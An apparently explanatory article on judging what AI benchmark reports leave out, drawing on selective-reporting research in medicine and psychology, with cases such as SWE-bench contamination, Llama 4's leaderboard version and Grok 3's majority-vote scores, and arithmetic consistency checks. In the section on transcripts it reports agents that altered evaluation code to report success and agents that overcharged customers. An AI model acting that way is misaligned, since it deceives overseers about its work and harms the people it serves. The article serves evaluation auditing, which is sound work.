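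An odds ratio of 2.4 can correspond to weak evidence because it isn't a likelihood ratio. Suppose authors incompletely report half of their significant outcomes. An odds ratio of 2.4 then means that they incompletely report about 71% of their non-significant outcomes. The likelihood ratio is 71 divided by 50, or about 1.4, so incomplete reporting would raise the probability that an outcome was non-significant from 50% to only 59%. If authors incompletely reported just 5% of their significant outcomes, the same odds ratio would give a likelihood ratio of about 2.2, so here too, a gap is weaker evidence when gaps are common.

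The estimates for benefits use 50 trials and those for harms use 18, because the other trials lacked the variety of outcomes needed for a comparison. Chan and colleagues also couldn't determine the statistical significance of many unreported outcomes. But Dwan, Gamble and colleagues (2013), in *Systematic Review of the Empirical Evidence of Study Publication Bias*, also identified three studies in which significant outcomes had higher odds of being fully reported.

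Researchers gave reasons for leaving out results on benefits in 23 trials. The most common were that the result wasn't significant, that the journal lacked space and that the outcome wasn't clinically important, each given for seven trials. Researchers who gave the first reason were admitting to selective reporting. The other two reasons may be innocent, though it is easier to decide that an outcome is unimportant after it has shown no effect.

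Protocols also reveal changes in method that the article alone doesn't show. *A systematic review of comparisons between protocols or registrations and full reports* includes a 2008 study in which 39 of 49 trials handled missing data differently from the protocol without acknowledging it. Readers can't make this comparison for an AI evaluation that has no registered plan.

Some medical researchers have studied how trial results differ when a report leaves out a detail. In a well-run trial, the staff who enrol patients don't know which treatment the next patient will receive, so they can't steer healthier patients toward the new drug. This is called *allocation concealment*. *The Need for Randomization in Animal Trials* recounts a 1995 finding by Schulz and colleagues that trials without clear concealment exaggerated odds ratios by 30%. If a treatment really cut the odds of death by 20%, that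 exaggeration would make the cut look like 44%.

Later estimates are lower. Wood and colleagues, cited in *Assessing the risk of bias in randomized controlled trials*, examined 804 studies and estimated the average exaggeration from missing concealment at 17%, with 9% for objective outcomes and 31% for subjective ones. *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* pools research on how trials generated their random sequences and finds an average exaggeration of 7% when the method was inadequate or unclear. That figure combines trials with a known flaw and trials whose reports said too little, so it doesn't show the average for the second group alone.

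The gap between objective and subjective outcomes may carry over to AI evaluations. If so, missing grading details should worry readers more when a person or a language model judged the answers than when a fixed test suite did.

### Refusals to share data in psychology

A refusal to share data looks like a more direct sign of something to hide. In *Willingness to Share Research Data*, Wicherts, Bakker and Molenaar (2011) studied 49 papers from two psychology journals whose authors had agreed in writing to share data for checking. They received data for only 21. Because they couldn't reanalyse the missing data, they looked for errors in the papers themselves by recalculating the p-values for 1,148 results presented as significant. Seven papers had at least one result that was not significant when recalculated, and the researchers had received no data for any of those seven.

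Claesen, Vanpaemel and colleagues (2023), in *Data sharing upon request and statistical consistency errors in psychology*, confirmed the original calculation using the original data, then repeated the test on 286 papers from four other journals. In this larger sample, the association almost disappeared. The table shows the likelihood ratios calculated from both sets of counts. A serious error is one that makes a non-significant result look significant.

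| | Wicherts and colleagues | Claesen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Papers with a serious error that did not share data | 7 of 7 | 14 of 21 |
| Papers without one that did not share data | 21 of 42 | 164 of 265 |
| Likelihood ratio | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| Share of all papers with a serious error | 14% | 7.3% |
| Share of non-sharing papers with a serious error | 25% | 7.9% |

Even in the original study, three quarters of the papers that withheld data had no serious error, although every paper with such an error had withheld its data. In the replication, knowing that an author hadn't shared data was practically useless for predicting a serious error. Claesen and colleagues then tried 36 combinations of statistical test and selection of results, and none showed a significant relationship.

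The replication doesn't prove that the first finding was a fluke, because it used papers from 2012 instead of 2004, covered different subjects, and relied on software for most of the extraction that people had done by hand. But the original result depended on only seven papers with serious errors. Three further studies in *Journal data sharing policies and statistical reporting inconsistencies in psychology* (Nuijten, Borghuis and colleagues, 2017) also found no overall relationship between data sharing and reporting errors.

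The conditions for the disclosure argument help explain these results. A trial protocol shows that researchers planned to measure an outcome, which removes much of the doubt that Dye described. Sharing data, by contrast, takes work whether or not the data contain errors, and an author who is unaware of a mistake has no reason to conceal it. Carelessness, as well as fear of exposure, could link errors to unshared data. Wicherts and colleagues suggested that careless researchers might both make more errors and keep data in a state that is hard to share. In that case, unshared data would still give readers a reason to doubt a score, even if no one was hiding an error.

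### Which omissions are informative

Readers almost never know the two probabilities in the rule, but they can judge whether a sound evaluator would have had a good reason to leave the result out. An omission deserves attention when the diagnostic meets at least one of four conditions, and more attention when it meets several:

- **It is cheap.** Cost then explains little. Counting the tasks that hit a time limit takes a short script, while paying programmers to attempt 500 bugs could take months.
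- **It is customary.** If most comparable reports include the result, few sound ones omit it, so the bottom of the likelihood ratio is small.
- **The software produces it by default.** The evaluator almost certainly had the number, which rules out the explanation that nobody measured it.
- **The same evaluator reported it for the previous model.** The evaluator has already paid for the method and decided that the result was safe to publish.

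The last condition is often the most useful because it compares an evaluator with its own past practice. Suppose a developer published how closely its grader agreed with people for three models in a row, then left this out for the fourth. Lack of money, skill or interest would not explain the omission well. The developer may still have a good reason, such as having retired the test. When OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified, it published its reasons and examples of the faulty tasks, so readers could judge both instead of guessing at a motive.

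A report can also contain evidence of a result it omits. If the methods section states that people regraded 200 answers but the results section gives no agreement rate, the evaluator presumably has one. Chan and colleagues likewise counted an outcome as unreported when an article mentioned it in the methods but not in the results.

These conditions mostly concern the bottom half of the ratio. The top half needs checking too, because a rare omission is informative only if a failure makes it more likely. Nuijten and colleagues studied a journal that in 2011 began encouraging authors to publish their data. Among its articles with statistical results that software could check, 11 of 128 had open data before the change and 118 of 135 did afterward. Withholding data had become unusual, yet across their three studies they found no sign that articles without open data had more errors. Before treating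 an omission as evidence of a failure, a reader should be able to explain how the failure would have led to it, either because the evaluator saw a bad number or because the same carelessness caused both.

In the coding example, the test distinguishes two omissions that a checklist would score alike. The harness recorded that 14 of the 500 tasks hit a limit. If the report left that out, a reader could reasonably wonder why, because the evaluator already had the number. But 14 tasks account for at most 2.8 percentage points of the score, so even a deliberate omission would conceal little. A missing score for human programmers could matter more to a buyer, but a reader could infer almost nothing about the evaluator from it, since few sound evaluations of this kind would include one.

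### Asking for the result before accusing anyone

Accusing every evaluator with the gap would produce many false accusations, even when the signal is strong. In the illustrative case that ended at 67%, 8 of the 24 accusations would be wrong. In the case that ended at 21%, 75 of the 95 would be wrong.

How sure a reader should be before making an accusation depends on how much harm a false one would do compared with keeping quiet about a real failure. If it would do three times as much, the reader should be more than 75% sure. Careless accusations fall mostly on evaluators who disclose a lot, because a reader can spot a missing agreement rate only in a report detailed enough to mention the grading. Other evaluators then learn that publishing less is safer.

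Requesting a missing result takes little effort, so it is worth doing even when a problem is much less likely. The request should name the result. When Chan and colleagues asked researchers whether their trials had any unreported outcomes, 42 of the 49 who replied said no, although the protocols and articles showed otherwise for all 42. The team then sent each researcher a list of the missing outcomes, and some explained why they had left them out. For the same reason, asking an AI evaluator "How many of the 500 tasks hit a limit, and did you count them as failures?" is better than asking "Did you leave anything out?"

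The request should also separate results that exist from those nobody has measured. *Nine ways a paper tells you it won't reproduce*, an opinion article based partly on Vadaliya's experience as a peer reviewer, distinguishes problems that authors can fix by editing the text from those that require a new study. An evaluator with complete logs can report the number of timeouts within minutes. If nobody has compared the automatic grader with people, the evaluator has to hire graders to measure an agreement rate, so a delay of several weeks would not be suspicious.

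A refusal or an unanswered message is weak evidence of a problem. Of the 28 authors who did not share data with Wicherts and colleagues, 13 never replied, 3 said that the data were lost or that they lacked time, and 12 promised to send the data later but still had not after six years. If a refusal by an AI evaluator were as informative as in the original psychology study, it would raise a 67% suspicion to 80%. If it were only as informative as in the replication, it would raise that suspicion to 69%. Nobody has measured how informative refusals are for AI evaluations.

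Journals may not help either. The *COMPare* project sent correction letters about 58 trials with misreported outcomes, and editors rejected most of its initial letters. A reader who gets no answer can still publish the facts without guessing at a motive: "The report doesn't say how many tasks hit a limit. We asked the evaluator on 3 March and had received no reply by 3 April." That statement is accurate whether the evaluator hid the number, lost it or never saw the message, and the evaluator can still supply the count later.

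## Common omissions and the failures they can hide

A missing result may hide a failure, or an honest evaluator may have a good reason for leaving it out. For each omission, the table gives one request that should help distinguish between the two. The rows are ordered by how well documented the related failures are, starting with the best documented.

| Missing from the report | Failure it can hide | Innocent explanation | Request |
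|---|---|---|---|
| Contamination check | The model saw the answers in training | Outsiders can't inspect training data | What is the score on tasks newer than the model's training data? |
| Identity of the tested model | A special version earned the score | The product name seemed enough | What does the released version score? |
| Baselines under the same conditions | The rival had fewer attempts or worse tools | Rerunning rivals costs money | What do both models score in one harness? |
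| Attempts per item | The score combines many attempts | One attempt seemed too obvious to mention | What is the average score of a single attempt? |
| Refusals, timeouts and cut-off answers | The setup failed, not the model | There were hardly any | How many items ended each way, and how did you score them? |
| Grader agreement with people | The grader accepts wrong answers or rejects right ones | Fixed tests seemed to need no check | How often did people overturn a pass, and how often a fail? |
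| Sample transcripts | The model copied answers or tampered with tests | Privacy, or dangerous content | May we read 20 successes chosen at random? |
| Ablations (reruns with one part changed) | One tool or answer format produced the result | Each extra run costs money | What does the new model score in the old setup? |
| Item count or excluded items | The evaluator dropped hard items | The items would not run | What is the score if every excluded item counts as a failure? |
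| Results per category | The model is weak on an important kind of task | Each category has too few items | Can you share item-by-item results? |
| Cost | Extra computing bought the score | Prices are confidential | How many tokens did an average item use? |
| A benchmark reported for the last model | The new model did worse | The benchmark is faulty or too easy | Did you run it, and what was the score? |

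The order is a judgement based on published cases, which are a biased sample because they usually become public only after someone has found a problem. These cases show that an omission can hide a failure, but not how often sound reports have the same omission, which is also needed to calculate a likelihood ratio. No known study has measured how accurately any of these omissions predicts a failure in an AI evaluation.

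### Contamination and the retirement of SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in August 2024, after experts reviewed 1,699 tasks from the original SWE-bench and kept 500. Eighteen months later, the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models or the tasks.

Of the 82 faulty tasks it found, about 49 had tests that accepted only one particular implementation, 26 tested for features missing from the description, and 7 had other faults. One task from SymPy, a mathematics library, comes from a code change that fixed three bugs, but the description covers only one. A model that fixes only that bug fails the tests for the other two.

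Some models passed tasks like these anyway, which made OpenAI suspect contamination. In a task from Django, a web framework, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only` that the description doesn't explicitly specify. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the parameter's name and a guess that Django had added it in version 4.1 or 4.2.

OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models about every task. GPT-5 had the task's description, official fix and tests, and up to 15 turns to draw out details. A judge model rated how much each reply revealed. Where it found strong contamination, another judge checked whether GPT-5 had given the answer away in its questions. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced the changed line of code when given only a task's identifier. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment from the affected file word for word. OpenAI published examples like these but no rate, so readers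 can't tell how many of the 500 tasks each model had memorized or how many points that added to its score.

Scores have since risen far above 84%, the limit if no model could pass the faulty tasks legitimately. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) lists Claude Opus 5 at 97.0% in September 2026. If that result covers all 500 tasks, Opus 5 failed only 15, so it passed at least 67 of the 82 faulty ones. It may have remembered the fixes or guessed the unstated requirements from the style of the surrounding code, or the maintainers may have repaired some tests, but the score alone doesn't show which.

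OpenAI advised developers to switch to SWE-bench Pro, where its probing had found fewer and milder signs of contamination, but withdrew that advice in July 2026, after the audit that put the share of broken tasks at about 30%. An automated filter had flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. OpenAI reports that AI agents supervised by a researcher confirmed 200 of these as broken, and that a separate review with five engineers per task confirmed 249. Some faults inflate scores because they let incomplete fixes pass. For 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, the engineers' most common complaint was that the tests checked too little. The company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro from its rankings because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

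In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) objects that OpenAI didn't publish its verdict on each task in either audit. Without those verdicts, nobody else can recalculate a score using only the sound tasks. Ganhotra also finds that developers now mention memorisation in footnotes to their own results. OpenAI did this for GPT-5.5's score on SWE-bench Pro in April 2026, and Anthropic did it for Claude Opus 4.7 on three versions of SWE-bench. These footnotes help, but a buyer also needs the score without the suspect tasks.

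A missing contamination check often has an innocent explanation, because outside evaluators can't search a developer's training data. They can still test for contamination without that access, as OpenAI did on two competitors' models. Another method compares a model's scores on items that closely resemble public training text with its scores on items that don't. Riddell, Ni and Cohan, whom Ganhotra cites, found gaps of 32% to 62.5% between these groups on two older coding tests. The gaps may be partly due to common problems also being easier.

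### Llama 4 and the model nobody could download

When Meta launched Llama 4 in April 2025, it reported a score of 1417 on LMArena's leaderboard for "an experimental chat version" of the Maverick model, according to the announcement text reproduced by Willison. That score ranked second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to *Llama's Mixture of Vision-Language Experts*. Meta released a different version of Maverick for download.

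Meta's leaderboard entry for Llama 4 included the word "Experimental", and LMArena's rules did not specifically forbid customised models, as heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out. But Meta didn't tell readers that the score did not apply to the model they could download.

LMArena responded on 8 April in a statement quoted by Willison (2025), saying Meta should have made clear that the model was "customized" to suit human preferences. It promised to change its policies and test the downloadable version, and it released more than 2,000 of the contests behind the score. The model's answers in these contests were long and heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. The Decoder took this as a sign that Meta had tuned the model for the benchmark (*Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests*, 2025). A few days later, the downloadable version entered the leaderboard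 in 32nd place, according to a post quoted in Tech Edition's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

Meta answered that it experiments with many versions and that this one was optimised for chat. Neowin's *Llama 4 maverick* reports that an executive denied manipulating the models to raise benchmark scores. In January 2026 Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit" and, according to Slashdot's *Results Were Fudged*, that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. LeCun was a senior insider but also a critic of the company, and The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* notes that he had claimed almost no involvement in Meta's language models since the first Llama. The fall from 2nd to 32nd is better evidence than the interview, because both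 versions were tested on the same leaderboard.

Readers could not tell from the score of 1417 why voters liked the model, but a few dozen sample transcripts would have shown them the emoticons. OpenAI's score for o3 on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, was also disputed, partly because the company had tested a different version from the one it later released.

In an older case, outsiders couldn't establish which model had produced the scores. In September 2024 Matt Shumer, who ran the start-up HyperWrite, announced Reflection 70B, calling it the best open model in the world. Independent testers downloaded the weights and got much lower scores. Shumer blamed a faulty upload and gave some testers access to a private service, which scored higher, but they couldn't check which model it was running. In October Sahil Chaudhary, whose company had supplied the training data, conceded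 that a bug in the evaluation code had inflated some of the mathematics results. With the saved outputs and a hash of the tested weights, testers could have distinguished the upload problem from the scoring bug within days.

### Grok 3 and the missing majority vote

xAI launched Grok 3 in February 2025 with scores on AIME 2025, a 30-question mathematics competition for school students. xAI's *Grok 3 Beta* (2025) gives 93.3% for the reasoning version and labels the figure "cons@64", meaning a majority vote over 64 attempts at each question. Critics objected to the comparison with OpenAI's o3-mini at its high effort setting, because that model's score came from single attempts. The figures below are from Data Phoenix's *The recently launched Grok 3 is already a subject of controversy*.

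| Model | Single attempt | Majority vote of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 | 77.3% | 93.3% |
| Grok 3 mini | 82% | 90.8% |
| o3-mini (high) | 86.6% | Missing from the comparison |

Both Grok models beat o3-mini when only they get a majority vote over 64 attempts, but they lose to it when every model gets one attempt. An OpenAI employee pointed out the mismatch on X. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, replied that xAI was copying OpenAI's own practice. Data Phoenix found this only partly true. OpenAI had given the majority vote to its older model, o1, to show that o3-mini could beat it even with that advantage. xAI gave the advantage to its newly launched models.

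xAI's announcement discloses the method and gives the single-attempt scores, but the label was easy to miss. The day after the launch broadcast, Interconnects' *Grok 3 and an accelerating AI roadmap* still raised the question of what the shaded parts of the bars represented. Expense is a weak excuse for omitting o3-mini's majority-vote score, because producing it would have taken 1,920 answers (64 for each of 30 questions) and comparing single attempts needed no new runs.

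Neither ranking is reliable. With 30 questions, a score of 86.6% has a standard error of about 6 points from the choice of questions, so o3-mini's 9-point lead over Grok 3 on single attempts could be chance. The dispute shows that the number of attempts can reverse a ranking, but not which model was better at mathematics.

By August 2026 xAI was more open about its comparisons. Onyx Digital Intelligence's blog post *The table was honest* describes xAI's table for Grok 4.6, in which rivals have the best score on seven of ten benchmarks. According to a footnote, each rival's figure is the best one available, whether the rival or someone else published it. This rule favors rivals, but the models still ran in different setups. Developers can also make a model look better by choosing old scores for its competitors, which McCaslin and colleagues list among known reporting problems. SWE-bench's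 maintainers provide a partial remedy for coding scores by running a separate "Bash Only" leaderboard to compare language models directly instead of whole agent systems.

### Refusals, timeouts and grader errors

Omitting counts of refusals and technical failures most often hides a score that is too low. Kirgis and colleagues distinguish hard refusals, where the model declines a task, from soft ones, where it stops engaging without explanation. Graders typically count both as failures. In some of the agent tests that Kirgis and colleagues review, tool-use errors account for at least half of the failed tasks.

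Whether an underestimate matters depends on the claim. It does little harm to a buyer, who gets a better model than the report promised, but in a test for dangerous capabilities it could make a dangerous model look safe. McCaslin and colleagues warn about developers who publish only results obtained with safeguards on, since the danger may reappear once someone bypasses them.

The error can also inflate a score. If all 14 tasks that hit a limit in the coding example failed, dropping them from the total would raise the score from 60% to 61.7%. The request in the table therefore covers both the number of such items and how the evaluator scored them.

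A single agreement rate isn't enough to show how a grader's errors affect the score. Suppose people check all 500 results in the coding example and agree with the tests on 90% of them. The true score is 70% if the 50 disagreements are all good fixes that the tests rejected, and 50% if they are all bad fixes that passed. The evaluator therefore needs to report overturned passes and overturned failures separately. Evaluators who use fixed test suites often skip this check in good faith because such tests seem objective, but the two SWE-bench audits found errors in both directions.

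Transcripts can reveal problems that don't show up in either count. Kirgis and colleagues cite agents that changed the evaluation code so that it reported success, and customer-service agents that refunded or charged more than double the correct amount. The reader should choose the sample or ask for a random one, since an evaluator is likely to pick presentable examples. If 25 of the coding example's 300 successes were copied, a random sample of 20 successes would have about an 83% chance of including at least one copied solution. SWE-bench, SWE-bench Pro and Terminal-Bench have begun to release logs with their results, so withholding all transcripts of an ordinary coding test is becoming harder to justify.

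### Changes to the setup

A developer that launches a new model often improves its scaffold at the same time, and readers can't tell from a single score which change produced the gain. Epoch AI faced this problem in February 2026, when it upgraded its scaffold, environments and token limits for SWE-bench Verified and model scores rose significantly. It gave the evaluation a new version number, re-evaluated key models and stopped showing the older results in its default chart. Anyone who compared a new model's score with an old model's pre-upgrade score would have credited the new model with some of the gain from the upgrade.

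The answer format can also hide a gain, as it did when o3 and o1 tied on the easier version of the virology test that Reed and colleagues examined. Evaluators often can't afford to run every such comparison. The most informative one they can afford is usually a single run of the new model in the old setup.

### The 477-task scores and excluded items

OpenAI omitted 23 of SWE-bench Verified's 500 tasks when it tested GPT-4.1 in April 2025, because their solutions would not run on its machines. Its two-sentence disclosure is close to exemplary. It gives the number of omitted tasks, the reason, and the worst case, in which all 23 count as failures and the score falls from 54.6% to 52.1%.

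In August 2025, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* reported a score of 74.9% and noted that all runs used a fixed subset of 477 tasks that worked on OpenAI's infrastructure. The same worst-case calculation, which counts the 23 omitted tasks as failures, gives 71.5%. The difference mattered more this time because OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5 for developers* (2025) presented 74.9% as the state of the art, and Anthropic had announced 74.5% for Claude Opus 4.1 two days earlier. By then, Anthropic had repaired the tasks that caused problems and was using all 500.

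To stay ahead on the full set, GPT-5 would have needed to solve about 16 of the 23 excluded tasks. At its average rate, it would have solved 17, so the exclusions probably didn't create its lead. But the 0.4-point lead was too small to mean much.

These exclusions have a strong innocent explanation. Epoch AI, which excludes 16 tasks, found that some tests needed network access and that some projects were incompatible with the software versions the task specified. At least one model had solved 11 of those 16 on a public leaderboard, so they weren't unusually hard as a group. Excluding them could change a score by at most 3.2 points, and only for a model that solved every other task and none of these. No evidence suggests that OpenAI excluded its 23 tasks for their difficulty.

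Omitting the item count matters more when the subset is small. Princeton HAL's *SWE-bench Verified Mini* is a random selection of 50 tasks, meant to make testing cheaper, and its chance error is about three times that of the full set. Readers would not know about this larger error if a report gave only the benchmark's family name and a percentage.

### Categories and cost

Willison browsed the data and found that 231 of SWE-bench Verified's 500 tasks come from Django. Only one comes from Flask, another web framework. A model that solved 90% of the Django tasks and 34% of the others would score 60%, the same as a model that solved 60% of each. A company buying a model for code that looks nothing like Django would want separate scores to tell the two apart.

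Tasks can be spread just as unevenly across difficulty levels. Using the reviewers' labels, OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* counts 196 easy tasks that should take a person less than 15 minutes and 45 hard ones that should take more than an hour. A model could score 60% without solving any of the hard ones. One task moves the hard group's score by 2.2 points, which is a good reason not to advertise separate scores for small categories. It doesn't justify withholding item-by-item results, which let readers group the tasks as they like. In none of the public cases did a developer leave out a category to hide a weak result, so this omission ranks low.

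Reports also often omit cost, although it can change a buyer's decision. Taking a majority vote of 64 uses about 64 times as many tokens as answering once, so the 16 points it added to Grok 3's score on AIME 2025 were expensive. Interconnects complained at the time that nobody could tell what the models in xAI's charts cost to run. A developer may have reasons to keep its internal costs private, but the number of tokens per item reveals little about them and lets customers work out their own bill.

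### When a benchmark disappears

The best-documented case of a developer publishing a result for its last model but not for its new one had a good explanation, although such an omission ought to be a strong signal. OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, when a competitor led it. Among the scores from before that date, There's An AI For That, a directory of AI products, lists Claude Opus 4.5 first, at 80.9%. A suspicious reader could have concluded that OpenAI dropped the benchmark because it was behind.

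The audit makes that reading much less likely to be the whole story, especially because OpenAI included its own GPT-5.2 among the contaminated models. Vals AI has also stopped testing new models on the benchmark because scores are now too close to the maximum to be useful. The faults were real, though a commercial motive may still have influenced the timing.

Developers may also replace a public benchmark with one that only they can run. Ganhotra gives the example of GPT-5.5, which OpenAI launched with a score of 73.1% on "Expert-SWE (Internal)", against 68.5% for GPT-5.4. The announcement didn't describe the tasks or how anyone had checked them, and gave no results for other companies' models. The choice isn't suspicious in itself, given the contamination of public tests. Readers can ask for a sample task, the number of tasks and the new model's score on the public test that the internal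 one replaced.

Developers may omit benchmarks from a model's first published results. Interconnects counted four language-model evaluations in the Grok 3 launch, while comparable models had launched with 10 to 20. According to Interconnects, Grok 3 very probably didn't beat its rivals in every category, though there was a slim chance that xAI had skipped the other tests to save time. Asking xAI "Which benchmarks did you run and not report?" would distinguish between these explanations, provided that xAI kept a list.

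## Checking the arithmetic of a published report

Readers need the evaluator to supply missing results, but they can check many published numbers themselves. A percentage must correspond to a whole number of correct answers, a total must match its parts, and an error bar must be consistent with the number of items. The table lists six checks that a short script can run.

| Check | What the report must give | Rule |
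|---|---|---|
| Granularity | Score and item count | Score × items is a whole number, within rounding |
| Category totals | Score and size of each category | Correct answers per category add up to the total |
| Error bar | Score, item count, standard error | Standard error is close to √(p(1 − p)/n) |
| Several attempts | Mean accuracy, pass@k, pass^k | pass^k ≤ mean ≤ pass@k ≤ k × mean |
| Confusion matrix | Size of each class and at least three scores | One set of whole-number counts produces every score |
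| Tokens and cost | Tokens per item, prices, limits | Tokens × price = cost, and no average exceeds a limit |

### Whole numbers of correct answers

Suppose a report gives a model 73.4% on the 198 questions of GPQA-Diamond. The granularity check has four steps:

1. Find the values that round to the reported score. For 73.4%, they run from 73.35% to 73.45%.
2. Multiply both ends by the number of items, which gives 145.2 and 145.4.
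3. Look for a whole number between them. Here there is none.
4. Repeat the test for two runs, three runs and so on, then for one run with a few items left out, and list the cases that fit.

| What the score might cover | Answers | Nearest counts | Fits 73.4%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One run | 198 | 145 (73.2%) and 146 (73.7%) | No |
| Average of two runs | 396 | 290 (73.2%) and 291 (73.5%) | No |
| Average of three runs | 594 | 436 (73.4%) | Yes |
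| One run without six questions | 192 | 141 (73.4%) | Yes |

One run on all 198 questions can't produce 73.4%, so the evaluator probably averaged several runs or left out some questions. Other scores in the same table can help narrow this down. If a second model scored 70.9%, an average of three full runs would still fit (421 of 594 correct), but a single run on 192 questions would not, because 136 correct answers give 70.8% and 137 give 71.4%.

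A single run on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified can only score a multiple of 0.2%, so Anthropic's 74.5% for Claude Opus 4.1 can't come from one run. OpenAI's 74.9% for GPT-5 on 477 tasks can't either, since 357 successes give 74.8% and 358 give 75.1%. An average of two or more runs would explain both scores, so neither suggests a mistake. But anyone calculating an error bar for them needs to know the number of runs.

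The simple check can fail if graders award partial credit. With quarter points, for example, a total of 145.25 out of 198 would give 73.4% in a single run. The check also gets weaker as the number of answers grows. With 198 answers, only 199 of the 1,001 possible scores from 0.0% to 100.0% can occur, so the check would catch about 80% of random scores. With 500 answers it would catch half, and with 1,000 or more it would catch none. If scores are reported to two decimal places, the check can catch some errors with up to about 10,000 answers.

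The idea comes from psychology, where researchers often average whole-number ratings. If 20 people each give a rating from 1 to 7, the average must be a multiple of 0.05, so 3.47 is impossible. Brown and Heathers (2017), in *The GRIM Test*, named the check after "granularity-related inconsistency of means" and tried it on 260 recent articles from leading journals. Of the 71 articles suitable for testing, 36 appeared to contain at least one impossible mean, and 16 of those appeared to contain several. The R package scrutiny, described in its guide *GRIM*, applies the test to percentages as well as means.

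Critics sometimes misapply the test. *Assumptions, Borderline Cases, and Misapplications of the GRIM Test in Forensic Metascience* (2026) gives examples from journal debates and from PubPeer, a site for comments on published papers. The test is valid only if the data are whole numbers and the critic knows the sample size.

### Categories that don't add up

Suppose a report on SWE-bench Verified gives scores of 90.0% on the 231 Django tasks, 34.2% on the other 269 and 62.1% overall. The category scores correspond to 208 and 92 successes, or 300 of 500 tasks, which is 60.0%. The reported 62.1% is the average of the two percentages, so the evaluator weighted the categories equally. Equal weighting is legitimate, but it raises the score by 2.1 points, and a reader comparing the result with someone else's 61% needs to know that it was used.

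A script should therefore calculate both averages. If neither matches, the report may have omitted a category or taken its category scores from a different run. Readers also need to check that the parts belong to the total. Open LLM Leaderboard v2, for example, combines six separately maintained benchmarks. The labels that Reuel and colleagues attach to each score help readers avoid adding scores that measure different things.

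### Error bars that don't fit the number of items

A score of 73.4% on 198 questions has a single-run standard error of √(0.734 × 0.266/198), or 3.1 points. An error bar of 1.8 points suggests that the evaluator ran the test three times and treated the results as answers to 594 separate questions, which is justified only if the model had about the same chance of success on every question. An error bar of 6.2 points is probably half the width of a 95% confidence interval, mislabelled as a standard error. The standard error can legitimately be higher if questions are related or lower if answers can receive partial credit.

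Dividing p(1 − p) by the square of the reported standard error also gives the implied number of independent questions. For a score of 73.4% with a standard error of 1.0 percentage point, that is about 1,950 questions.

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues applied this kind of reasoning to an influential 2022 paper from DeepMind. In that paper, Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 language models to find out how to divide a computing budget between a larger model and more training data, then used the results to train a model called Chinchilla. One of their three methods fitted a formula that predicts a model's error from its size and amount of training data. From this formula they estimated the exponent that describes how quickly the best model size grows with the budget, and reported a confidence interval of 0.454 to 0.455.

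Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered much of Hoffmann and colleagues' data from a scatter plot, because the paper's PDF stored the position and color of each point. The position gave a model's size and training computation, and the color gave its error to within about 0.01. They recovered 245 runs and set aside five outliers. Their interval for the exponent was about 50 times as wide as the published one. An interval narrows with the square root of the number of runs. Matching the published width would therefore take about 2,500 times as many runs, or 600,000, but Hoffmann and colleagues probably had fewer than 500.

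The re-analysis also contains a small arithmetic error. It prints the calculation as 240 × 2,116, which is about 508,000, not the figure it reports. Both figures are at least a thousand times what Hoffmann and colleagues had, so the conclusion holds.

One of the original paper's lead authors then explained the cause. The fitting program averaged the errors across runs instead of adding them up, which made the numbers so small that the program stopped before reaching the best fit. It also stopped early each time it refitted the formula to estimate the uncertainty, so the estimates barely moved from their starting values and looked extremely precise.

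The fitted formula also contradicted the paper's other two methods. It implied that developers should use about 70 tokens of training data for each model parameter, while the other methods supported about 20, the ratio used for Chinchilla. The corrected fit also gives about 20, which supports the paper's best-known recommendation. Part of the poor fit came from rounding one exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28 in the paper, which changes one term of the formula by about 13% for a typical dataset.

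*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues, 2025) later checked the same paper by recalculating the sizes of 50 models from their listed dimensions, using a standard formula. All 50 differed from the published sizes, by 3.6% to 15.2%. Changing a single 4 in the formula to a 5 made 44 of them match, so the published sizes may reflect a different way of counting parameters. The main results stayed about the same whichever sizes Schaeffer and colleagues used.

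### Scores from several attempts

When mean accuracy, pass@k and pass^k come from the same attempts, the mean can't be lower than pass^k or higher than pass@k. Pass@k also can't exceed k times the mean, because each task it counts as solved needs at least one success in k attempts. A model with a mean accuracy of 15% can therefore reach at most 75% on pass@5.

With two attempts per task, pass@2 plus pass^2 exactly equals twice the mean success rate, because a task solved twice counts toward both metrics and a task solved once counts only toward pass@2. If the mean is 60% and pass@2 is 70%, pass^2 must be 50%.

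Each extra attempt must also add no more to the score than the one before. Scores of 40%, 45% and 55% for pass@1, pass@2 and pass@3 are impossible if they come from the same set of runs, since the third attempt adds 10 points after the second added only 5. An evaluator who took pass@1 from one set of runs and pass@3 from another could report such numbers honestly, but should disclose this because the difference between the two scores no longer measures only the benefit of extra attempts.

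### Precision, recall and accuracy

Some evaluations sort items into two classes, such as harmful and harmless requests. A *confusion matrix* is a table of the four possible outcomes: harmful requests that the model flags or misses, and harmless requests that it flags or lets through. *Precision* is the share of flagged requests that are harmful. *Recall* is the share of harmful requests that the model flags.

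Suppose a test has 100 harmful and 1,000 harmless requests, and the report gives a recall of 81%, a precision of 45% and an accuracy of 84.6%. The recall means the model flagged 81 harmful requests. For a precision of 45%, it must have flagged about 180 requests, including 99 harmless ones, and let the other 901 harmless requests through. Its accuracy would then be (81 + 901)/1,100, or about 89%, so at least one of the three scores is wrong. A precision of 35.1% would fit the other two scores, with 81 harmful requests among 231 flagged.

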